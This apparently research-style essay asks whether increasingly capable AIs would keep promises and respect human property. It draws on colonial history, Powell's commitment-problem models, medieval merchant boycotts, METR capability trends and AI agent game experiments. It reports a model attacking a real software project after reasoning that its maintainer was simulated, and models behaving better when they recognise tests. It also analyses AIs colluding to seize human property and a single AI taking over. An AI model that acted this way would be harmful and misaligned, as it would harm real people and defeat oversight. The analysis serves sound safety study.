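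Its arguments were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

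The pattern resembles the temptation that Hume saw in Europeans' treatment of American Indians. A person was in the way of a goal, and Mythos 5 reasoned that this person didn't count, even though it had no racial hatred and no land to gain. The comparison is limited because security exercises often do contain simulated people, so some suspicion was reasonable, and because the evidence comes from one kind of task.

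Newer models did better in another 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have behaved better partly because they were better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it usually concluded that its tools' responses were fake.

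These results suggest that AIs have learned a lot of human morality and can apply some of it in unfamiliar situations. They give much less reason to think that an AI will act on that morality when it conflicts with a difficult goal. People often fail in the same way, but we have had thousands of years to learn when human compassion fails, and we have only a few years of experience with AI.

Researchers could test the historical question more directly by having a model trade repeatedly with a weaker partner over a long period and promise it a share of the profits. They would gradually make the partner less useful and let it punish a broken promise in only some runs. If the model kept its promises only when the partner could punish it, its earlier record of keeping them would not be evidence of compassion.

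### Rules for those whose values we can't see

We already live with powerful organisations whose values we can't inspect, and we mostly judge them by rules. Someone might leave a partner who does their share of the housework but doesn't love them, and still buy paint without asking whether the manufacturer cares about rivers. An inspector can find out whether the paint factory polluted a river or denied its workers their breaks, but nobody could establish that all its decisions were the best possible by everyone's values.

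The same approach may suit AI. If a model can correctly explain that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out, asking about its values is a poor way to predict what it will do. It is easier to check whether the model follows a simple rule against touching other people's systems. But the paint manufacturer obeys its rules largely because inspectors can close the factory.

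## The speed of change

AI is changing much faster than the balance of power did in almost all the historical cases, so people who try to oversee it may end up relying on outdated knowledge. Inspectors can learn how a paint factory works because it changes little from year to year. If the owners rebuilt it every few months, the inspectors would keep checking for faults in machinery that was no longer there.

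### Centuries, decades and months

| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Landed aristocracies lose their dominance in industrial countries | 100 to 200 years |
| The Cherokee go from their first boundary treaty with the United States to removal (1785–1838) | 53 years |
| Tlaxcala's council goes from its strongest years to having its officers in prison (about 1550–1600) | about 50 years |
| British settlers take over Tasmania (1803–1832) | 29 years |
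| Cortés lands in Mexico and takes Tenochtitlan (1519–1521) | just over 2 years |
| AI goes from one-hour tasks to tasks of up to 27 hours (2025–2026) | 20 months |

The last row comes from METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the mostly software tasks AI can complete about half the time are doubling in length every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The population of the United States, whose growth did much to push the Cherokee off their land, doubled about every 24 years between 1790 and 1840.

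Task length measures skill at a certain kind of work, though, and an AI that can do 27-hour tasks isn't 27 times as powerful as one that can do one-hour tasks. The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3.

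AI is also weaker at work that computers can't easily check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

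Kinniment and colleagues measured what AI can already do, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, tries to predict when it will reach certain milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Forecasts like these can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

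### Powell on shifting power

Fast change can destroy a bargain that would have survived the same change at a slower pace. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), the political scientist Robert Powell identified the conditions under which this happens, even when two sides know everything about each other's strength.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide what a territory produces each year. Let B be the value today of everything they will ever divide. The rising state could expect to get X by fighting now and X′ by fighting next year. The declining state could expect to get Y by fighting now. As before, d is the weight each state puts on next year compared with this year.

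If they keep the peace this year, the rising state will insist on at least X′ next year, because it could get that much by fighting. So the most that peace can offer the declining state is B − dX′. If Y is larger than this, the declining state does better by fighting now. Rearranged, the condition is:

dX′ − X > B − (X + Y)

The left side is how far power shifts in one year, and the right side is the surplus the two states would destroy by fighting.

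Suppose the territory produces 5 a year and d is 0.95, so B is 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. A war would destroy a fifth of this, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning today, so X is 0.3 × 80 = 24, Y is 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the surplus is 100 − 24 − 56 = 20.

If the rising state's chance of winning grows by one percentage point a year, X′ is 24.8. The left side is then 0.95 × 24.8 − 24, or about −0.4, far below 20. A deal is possible this year and in every later year, even though the rising state's chance reaches 80 percent after fifty years. If the chance jumps to 80 percent in a single year, X′ is 64 and the left side is 0.95 × 64 − 24 = 36.8, above 20. Peace is then worth at most 39.2 to the declining state, while fighting is worth 56, so it fights.

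Spreading the same shift over a few years would not prevent war. Even if the declining state received everything the territory produced in the meantime, no deal could satisfy both sides unless the shift took more than seven years. The slow shift can be peaceful, but the declining state still loses a lot. After fifty years it could expect to get only 16 by fighting, and it may have to accept a deal worth about that much.

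*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts in power between states as exceedingly rare. This rarity may be one reason so many weak states lived for decades beside much stronger neighbours, and it makes their survival weaker evidence about AI.

### The temptation to act early

If AI keeps improving, people are the declining side, and they could fight early just by shutting down or retraining a model. Fighting early is more tempting when it would do less damage. In the example, with a conflict that would destroy only 5 percent of the total instead of 20, the peace would break down if the rising side's chance of winning went from 30 percent to just over 37 percent in a year. According to *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), Powell's result is that the declining side keeps the peace only if war would harm it enough. As people come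 to depend on AI, they will have more to lose by shutting it down, but they may also become less able to do so.

States could face the same temptation with each other. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that a state which used AI to turn a small military lead into a decisive one might provoke its rivals to attack first. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

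AI models can follow this logic too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a shift in power, they reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. But at least one scenario's instructions included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, so the games are weak evidence of what models would do without such a hint.

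### Promises by a future stronger self

The rising side could try to prevent an early attack by promising to be generous later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why this fails if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The side that used to be weak is "certain to want to renege" once it is strong. The other side expects this, so it uses its power while it still has it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem for a United States that is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Other countries might doubt its promises for two reasons. Any sacrifice it made now to prove its good intentions could be tiny compared with what it would later gain by breaking its word. Its intentions might also change, because its leaders would never have held so much power before.

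The second problem could be worse for an AI. Its makers may retrain it or replace it with a new model, so one system could make a promise that a different one would have to keep. Even an honest AI might not be able to tell us what goals its successor will have.

### What slow change allowed

Slow change gave societies time to build new institutions. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. Modern legislators move faster, but the European Union's AI Act still took forty months from its proposal in April 2021 to come into force. ChatGPT was released during that time, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At the pace METR now measures, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about eleven times in forty months.

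The weaker side could also adapt, as Japan did. American warships arrived there in 1853, and by 1899 the country had ended foreigners' immunity from its courts. That was fast for a whole society, but it took 46 years. Children who start school today will probably not finish until the late 2030s, about ten years after the date by which Lifland and colleagues think AI may well surpass the best human experts.

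People could use AI to adapt faster, but this would help more in some areas than in others. Chan and colleagues expect that attackers and defenders of computer systems could both work at AI speed. But a biological virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Slow change also left time to redress old wrongs. New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to examine breaches of its 1840 treaty with the Māori, but did not let it consider claims going back to 1840 until 1985. The settlements that followed were worth a small fraction of the value of the land the Māori had lost. A government whose members were born long after most of the breaches made these settlements with descendants of the people who had suffered them.

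New institutions seem the most likely of these to work if the change takes only a few years, because people can prepare them beforehand. Chan and colleagues say that legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, and would come too late if work on them began only once the dangerous capabilities existed. Adapting to AI would be much harder unless people trusted AI itself to help them. Late redress doesn't depend directly on speed, but it requires that the victims have living descendants and that the strong change their minds. Among humans, this change often came with new generations, but an AI might keep the same goals for centuries, or its makers might replace it within a year.

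Time alone was not enough, though. The Cherokee had half a century and used it well, and they still lost their land.

### Thinking faster

AI could also think much faster than people. Assadi notes that a model available in early 2026 could summarise a 50,000-word book in 10 seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 200 minutes just to read it, 1,200 times as long. But the AI still has to wait for experiments, deliveries and court dates, so it can't do everything 1,200 times as fast.

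Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may already let researchers at Anthropic do in one day what would otherwise take ten. At that rate, a government that took a year to respond to them would give them time to do ten years' work.

An AI that thinks faster might also be harder to deter. Suppose an AI gives each year of its own experience 0.95 times the weight of the year before. If it experiences ten years for each calendar year, the weight it puts on the next calendar year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. In the example of the construction firms, cooperation could last if this weight was at least 0.5, so a penalty that came a year later could still deter the AI. If the AI experiences a hundred years for each calendar year, the weight falls to about 0.006, and the penalty would hardly matter. This assumes that the AI's impatience depends on how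 much time it experiences. If it discounts the future only because someone might shut it down, thinking faster would make no difference.

### Why Assadi needs a slow takeoff

Assadi thinks a slower takeoff would make AI property rights protect people better, because AIs would have more time to come to depend on existing law. In the AXRP interview, Filan described a world around 2100, after AIs had worked alongside people for a few decades, and Assadi agreed that this was what he had in mind.

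He expects the change to be gradual partly because AI's skills are uneven. When he wrote, the best models were better at competitive programming than almost any professional, yet they struggled to book a flight, though in people those abilities tend to go together. So he doubts that AI will go straight from being too limited to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it. For a time it would still need people for some things and have reasons to rely on their laws.

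A takeoff of a year or two would be more like the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Manco Inca's forces learned to beat the Spaniards within a few years, but that was too late. The comparison is imperfect because the gap between the two sides had developed over centuries, and only their meeting was sudden. Unlike the Incas, people today have a warning, because they already live with AI and can watch the gap develop.

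The fast takeoff that worries Assadi could come from a software intelligence explosion. To judge whether one is possible, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for this difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1.

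Chan and colleagues work through an example. They use λ for how much progress increases with more research labour and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so r = λ/β. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate then rises by a factor of

2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31

and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. If we took the formula literally, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months, which is impossible, so it must fail at some point.

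Assadi had less confidence in such estimates. The most reliable one in software, which was also the lowest, came from computer chess, where researchers could count actual improvements to a program. Reliable estimates outside software, such as those for soybean yields, are usually below 1, though those for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He therefore gave only even odds that r had recently been above 1 in AI.

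He gives an actual explosion an even lower probability, 5 to 10 percent, partly because AI would then have to generate all its own data. He notes that this can work for chess but not for geography, where discovering new facts requires observing the world.

### What later evidence does to his estimate

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use have central values for r between 1.2 and 1.9 in the three areas, which seem to count against Assadi. But the uncertainty is large, and in two of the areas the plausible range includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues also accept Assadi's main point, that data from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips probably make r look too high.

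METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. METR estimated that capabilities at the company were improving about twice as fast as before, though its staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at that point. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

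Cotra explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a large effect. Better AI comes from both more training chips and better software, so if only software is speeding up, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better software takes both research labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar boost of about twelve times. In this calculation, ten times the labour only doubles the pace because progress also depends on chips.

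Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now considers an explosion moderately more likely but thinks it "could still go either way". Progress sped up even though the growth in training chips did not, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour hardly helps without more chips. But a shortage of chips could still limit progress to several times today's pace.

The speed of change depends partly on how researchers test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. Their main estimate suggests that extra labour can largely make up for a lack of chips, but this may not hold if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs.

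Making AI cheaper to run might not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which AI must also take over the research tasks that only people can do, and the slower of these two kinds of progress determines whether an explosion occurs. The tests that METR's staff found useless suggest that some of those tasks remain.

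Assadi's 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion now looks too low. Nobody has measured r with a fixed supply of chips, so a precise replacement would be a guess, but the evidence since January 2026 doesn't seem to justify odds of ten to one against. His argument could also fail without an explosion. Davidson expects progress to become much faster once AI does all the research, even if it does not keep accelerating. People might then have only a few years, instead of decades, to bring AIs into the property system. That process has hardly begun, because AIs still can't own anything.

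### Attempts to slow it down

People can partly control the speed of change for now, but not an AI's biology or the width of the gap it could eventually open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. It would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

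Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would reduce the left side of Powell's inequality. If it worked, it would weaken the temptation to act early and give institutions time to catch up.

The amounts of time involved are small, however. Ninety days is less than METR's current doubling time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The company's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and one company's pause does not stop the others.

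A limit also needs a measure that companies can't easily cheat. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Any agreement would also face a commitment problem, because a company that secretly kept going could gain a lead while the others waited. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of checking compliance before they need them.

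## Third parties: who would see a broken promise and respond

If AI companies agreed to slow down, someone would have to notice if one of them cheated, and someone would have to be able to punish it. The same is true of a promise from a strong party to a weak one. People who can't enforce such a promise themselves have often depended on rival governments, the stronger side's future partners, or its internal critics and courts. It is much less obvious who would help people if far more capable AI broke a promise to them.

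### When witnesses helped

In 1885 the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal ruler of the Congo, partly because he had promised to look after its people. His agents forced them to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who brought in too little. Around 1900 Edmund Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company, noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the goods and started a campaign. A British consul confirmed the abuses in 1904, and in 1908 the Belgian state took the territory from the king. By then a very large number of people, perhaps millions, had died.

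Leopold was vulnerable because he needed other governments and the Belgian parliament. Criticism alone often achieved much less. In 1830 the colonial secretary, George Murray, warned the governor of Tasmania that destroying the island's people would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. No foreign power was going to punish Britain over Tasmania, and most of the Tasmanians died anyway. The Cherokee won in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but the court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling.

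Third parties also have to find out that a promise was broken. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that reputation can keep traders honest even if the same two rarely meet, as long as others know how they have behaved. Nobody in a large community can keep track of everyone, but medieval merchants had private judges who made this much easier. A breach by an AI might be harder to spot than a burned village, because it could look like a computer error or a change in the small print.

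### Cheating one merchant at a time

A medieval ruler who wanted foreign merchants to visit had to convince them that he would protect them and their goods. But once they arrived, he could rob them or let his subjects do it. The economic historian Avner Greif developed a theory of this problem with Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast in 1994. His later account, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why each victim's threat never to come back was not enough.

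Suppose a city has 1,000 merchants who together trade goods worth 10,000 a year. The city takes 10 percent of this in tax and spends 4 percent on protecting the merchants, which leaves it a profit of 600. If it stops protecting one merchant, it saves 0.4. He never returns, but the city already has about as many merchants as its market can use, so the others take over nearly all his business. The city loses less in tax than it saves on protection.

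Word of mouth may not help much. If five of the victim's friends also stay away, the city still has 994 other merchants, who can take over most of the lost trade.

A boycott by everyone is different. With a d of 0.9, losing 600 a year from next year onwards costs the city 600 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 5,400 in today's terms. It would save only 400 even by cheating every merchant at once. If t is the tax and c is the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade, the threat of a joint boycott can keep the city honest when

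c ≤ (t − c) × d/(1 − d).

In the example, this is true for any d of at least 0.4. The merchants are safe if the city expects all of them to respond when it cheats one, even though each merchant is worth almost nothing to the city.

But a boycott tempts merchants to break it. When most merchants stay away, the city badly needs the few who still come, so it has good reason to treat them well. Greif therefore argues that merchants needed an organisation that could call a boycott, tell everyone about it and punish members who ignored it. He thinks this was an important job of the merchant guilds.

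### What happened in Bruges

Some boycotts worked without much organisation. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish merchants a 10 percent tariff, although Islamic law specified 5 percent. The merchants sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge.

In 1280 German merchants in Bruges, in what is now Belgium, and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to a nearby town because of repeated abuses. They returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but went on mistreating the Germans. The German office in Bruges could give orders only to merchants who were in the city, so it could not stop others from coming during a boycott.

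The German towns gradually learned to act together in a league known as the Hansa. Their boycott of Bruges from 1307 to 1309 succeeded without the other foreigners taking part, and Bruges kept the resulting agreement for decades. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, one of the Hansa's own towns. Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two years later.

A broken promise could also frighten off future partners for a long time. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and better treatment. The merchants came back, and people in Tabriz robbed them and killed many. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they wanted guarantees that he could not give, and they stayed away despite the lost profits.

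Historians disagree about how the guilds stopped their members from breaking boycotts. In *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) report that guilds almost never expelled anyone for doing so. The German towns did expel Bremen in 1284, but its merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for the next 74 years. Von der Fehr and Harbord think boycotts held because guilds demanded compensation before they would resume trade with a city. This gave the city reason to settle with the guild as soon as it could, and to cheat any merchants who broke the boycott in the meantime, so merchants had little to gain by breaking it.

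The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie rejects the idea that guilds made trade safer for everyone, and sees them as monopolies that enriched their members and powerful rulers at other people's expense. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed its competitors. Both views are a warning about AI, because a guild protects its members. AIs could form an alliance that reliably punished anyone who cheated an AI, while people might be no better off than the German merchants in Bruges were when the Italians and Spaniards there were safe.

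### What people could withhold together

At present, people could withhold almost everything AI systems need, including electricity, chips, repairs, land and legal permission to operate. But one person's refusal would matter very little, because an AI that cheated one landlord could rent from another, just as a city could do without one merchant.

Thompson imagines people refusing to produce a surplus until a superintelligence pays in advance, but his model treats humanity as a single player. Billions of people would have to refuse together, while the superintelligence could offer some of them very good terms to keep working. Bruges failed to win over Cologne, but if an AI could make the same offer to every city on Earth, at least one would probably accept.

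A smaller group might do better. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so they could organise a refusal much more easily than the world's cleaners or farmers could. This would give people some power as long as AIs could not run the chip factories themselves.

Greif also notes that rulers often helped foreign merchants to organise, although this made the merchants stronger. The rulers wanted their trade, and merchants were more willing to trust a ruler's promise if they could punish him for breaking it. An AI that wanted something from people might choose to leave them able to retaliate for the same reason, but it would not have that reason if it wanted nothing from them.

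### The last AI in the line

Assadi hopes that other AIs would respond to a breach. In his example of three grades of AI, the weakest, A, sees humans lose their property and fears being next. He added in the AXRP interview that even AIs who weren't at risk of this themselves might employ or trade with others who were.

But suppose C, the strongest, is also the best AI that anyone can ever build. It has no successor to fear, so it can rob B. B can foresee this, and if C will rob it whatever it does, B gains nothing by sparing A. A can foresee that too, so A gains nothing by sparing humans. The same reasoning applies to a line of a hundred grades, as long as everyone knows where the line ends.

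The argument is much stronger if no generation of AI knows whether it will be the last. Suppose each generation, when it becomes the strongest, follows one rule: leave weaker parties' property alone unless they broke this rule themselves. Suppose also that a generation could gain 1 by robbing everyone weaker, and will have savings of 5 by the time a stronger generation replaces it. Let q be the chance that a stronger generation ever comes. Robbery then gains 1 but loses 5q on average, so it is a net loss if q is above 20 percent. An AI therefore has reason to follow the rule even if it thinks a stronger successor is only reasonably likely.

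A successor that knew it was the last would ignore the rule, which weakens the protection but doesn't necessarily destroy it. If there is a 90 percent chance of a successor, and half of all successors would know they were the last, following the rule saves an AI's property in 45 percent of cases, still well above 20 percent. But if some generation became confident that nothing stronger would follow, it would have no reason to keep following the rule, and humans would lose the rule's protection along with everyone else.

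Assadi suggested that there might never be a clear last generation of AIs. Even after engineers had run out of ways to improve an AI, fashions and ways of running companies would keep changing. His example was Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber wristbands that were once a craze. The AIs that were best at making them could lose their work to AIs that were better at making the next fad. But Assadi's argument depends on AIs fearing that they will become too weak to defend their property. Changing fashions might make them worry about their incomes, but an AI that has gone out of fashion may still be strong enough to defend what it owns.

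Filan imagined a final stage in which the best possible AIs do 60 percent of the world's work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If robbing humans set off the strike Assadi has in mind, the best AIs might lose 4 a year from then on. With a d of 0.9, that loss is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 today, so they would leave human property alone if it was worth less than 40 to them.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, since a computer is much easier to ruin than a field. He also expected small, cheap AIs to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. I wouldn't rely on either guess about future computers, but the medieval evidence suggests a more immediate difficulty. The weaker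 AIs would have to strike together, and the strongest could promise safety to any group that kept working.

### A line that makes a seizure look like an exception

All of this assumes that the weaker AIs would think the same could happen to them. They might instead see the seizure as something that happens only to humans, much as English landowners watched the king take the monasteries without fearing for their own estates.

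A clear line between humans and AIs would make it easier for AIs to seize human property, for two reasons. Anyone who wants to rob a minority normally has to recruit allies in secret, but AIs wouldn't need to if everyone already expected them to side with each other. The line would also give them an obvious place to stop. If no other division is as sharp, the remaining owners have less reason to expect another seizure.

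One remedy would be to make the division between humans and AIs less sharp, through many different kinds of AI, people who had partly merged with machines, and firms, friendships and trades that included both. Separate laws or courts for humans and AIs would make it sharper. Assadi similarly asks why a future war would set AIs against humans instead of one mixed coalition against another. He doesn't find current AI culture very alien, and says most leading models' values are closer to his own than the average person's are. But in the AXRP interview he did not rule out that AIs might develop nationalist ideologies of their own.

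In human history, family ties between groups have protected people in some cases but not in others. When Jewish men were held in Berlin's Rosenstrasse, their non-Jewish wives protested for them. John Ross, the Cherokee chief who fought removal, had mostly Scottish ancestors, and many other Cherokee families had white relatives. These ties did not save Cherokee land, because Georgia's laws separated Cherokees from whites even when they were related.

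The kind of mixing matters too. An AI that co-owns a factory with a thousand people gains if someone cancels the people's shares, but an AI that has lent those people money against their houses loses if someone takes the houses. People would probably be safer if AIs were their lenders and tenants rather than their fellow shareholders.

### Do AI agents punish cheats?

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents will punish unfairness at their own expense. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can give up 0 to 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the divider's earnings, and gets nothing in return.

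The researchers compared 4,068 AI agents, built from four models, with 1,017 people. The AI agents punished more often, and the cost affected their decisions less. People punished more as the split became more unfair, whereas the AI agents' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also reports high rates of punishment by several models in a very similar game. Witnesses who punish almost regardless of the cost would be a strong deterrent.

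AI agents have been less reliable when they had a stake in the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents paid into a common pot and could then fine each other. They tended to fine the agents that had paid in the most. The fines an agent imposed were also almost unrelated to the fines it had received in the previous round, so there was little sign of retaliation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members couldn't. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, became free-riders, leaving others to bear the costs of cooperation.

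The size of the penalty also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), researchers told some agents to cheat and others to punish both cheats and anyone who failed to punish them. When the model chose the penalties, cheating took over by the second round. When each punishment reduced the cheat's payoff by 6 and the punisher's by 1, the punishers took over.

These were mostly older models playing for points, and an agent that punishes when told to may not do so unprompted. We also learn little from the games about whether an AI would punish another AI for cheating a human. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same broken promise many times, changing only whether the victim was a person or an AI, and letting it give up some of its own resources to punish the offender. If it gave up much less when the victim was a person, we couldn't rely on Assadi's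 witnesses to respond when an AI cheats a human.

### Looking inside another AI

People who witness a theft worry partly because they learn what the thief might do to them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may have better evidence of how another AI would treat them, because they might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to make their trustworthiness easy to confirm.

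AIs that can inspect each other's minds may have less reason to shun one that robs a human. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of AIs would rob other AIs, and that these are three times as likely as the rest to rob humans. An AI that sees another rob a human should then raise its estimate that the robber is dangerous to AIs from 10 to 25 percent, which is enough to deter it from trading with the robber. But if the robber had already passed an inspection of its mind that is right 99 percent of the time, the robbery would raise the estimate only from about 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and the observer could safely keep trading.

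Yudkowsky and Soares also think that two AIs could build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. People couldn't take part in such a deal, because they couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest design from a trick.

Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and have more in common with brains than with software that can be formally verified. He also notes that human brains can be scanned, so AIs may not have a clear advantage. If two parties built an AI together, the less sophisticated one might lack the skill to check it. This problem would affect weak AIs as well as people, and AIs that couldn't check a stronger one would still have to judge it by its past behaviour, including how it had treated humans.

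For now, Assadi's description of neural networks is broadly right, and researchers still struggle to work out a model's motives from what happens inside it. Many of them are working hard on this problem because people need to know whether they can trust AI. If the researchers succeed, AIs could use the same methods to check whether they can trust each other, and would have less need to care how other AIs treat people.

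### One AI and no witnesses

If AIs merged their interests in a joint successor, that would also leave nobody outside it to object. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI could arise this way, or because one system made a breakthrough and used its lead to control the rest. They say that whether this will happen is a hard question. They count any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies working towards the same end would be one AI.

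If millions of AI agents were all copies of three models, there might be only three independent parties to object to a broken promise, and three parties can reach a secret agreement much more easily than millions can. Many powerful and truly different AIs would make such an agreement harder, even if humans had no power.

Filan asked Assadi about cases less extreme than a single AI that quickly outgrows everyone else. Assadi said that one AI pulling ahead slowly, or twenty AIs pulling ahead quickly, would each be worse than many AIs developing gradually, but not as bad as one AI pulling ahead quickly. He had no firm view on which of these two middle cases was worse.

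Some people within human empires objected to what their empires were doing. Las Casas complained to the king of Spain, and Samuel Worcester went to prison for defying Georgia's laws. Copies of a single AI might include no dissenters, because they would share the same goals.

### Observers far away

In the AXRP interview, Filan described how civilisations that a dominant AI has never met might still restrain it, an idea he had discussed with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. The universe is probably very large and may contain many other civilisations. Some of them presumably evolved roughly as we did, so we can guess something about what they want. That might be enough for acausal coordination, a bargain made without any communication. An AI might treat humans well as its side of such a bargain if it thought distant civilisations would want it to.

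Assadi objected that we know far too little about these civilisations. For every one that would reward an action, he could imagine another that would punish it. He compared the idea to Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures anyone who failed to help create it. He thinks the basilisk is useful mainly for showing how absurd it is to bargain with beings we know nothing about.

Filan replied that evolution might often produce creatures that want to trade, but would rarely produce creatures that specifically want to ruin other people's trades. Assadi answered that creatures might ruin trades simply because they wanted the opposite of what the first group wanted. He thought evolution only very weakly constrains what a civilisation might value.

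The disagreement is hard to settle because small differences in probability could decide it. Suppose sparing humans leaves an AI 1 unit worse off, and a distant observer who cared would make it 1,000 units better or worse off. If observers who favour mercy and observers who oppose it each have a 1 percent chance of existing, their expected effects cancel out. If the first chance is 1.2 percent, mercy brings the AI 2 units on average, which is more than the 1 it loses, so it should spare us. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a fifth of a percentage point.

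Someone running a simulation would be a closer kind of observer. An AI that suspected its whole world was a test might behave well in case the testers were watching. But Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project suggests that such an AI might also behave badly, because it may doubt that there is anyone in its world to harm.
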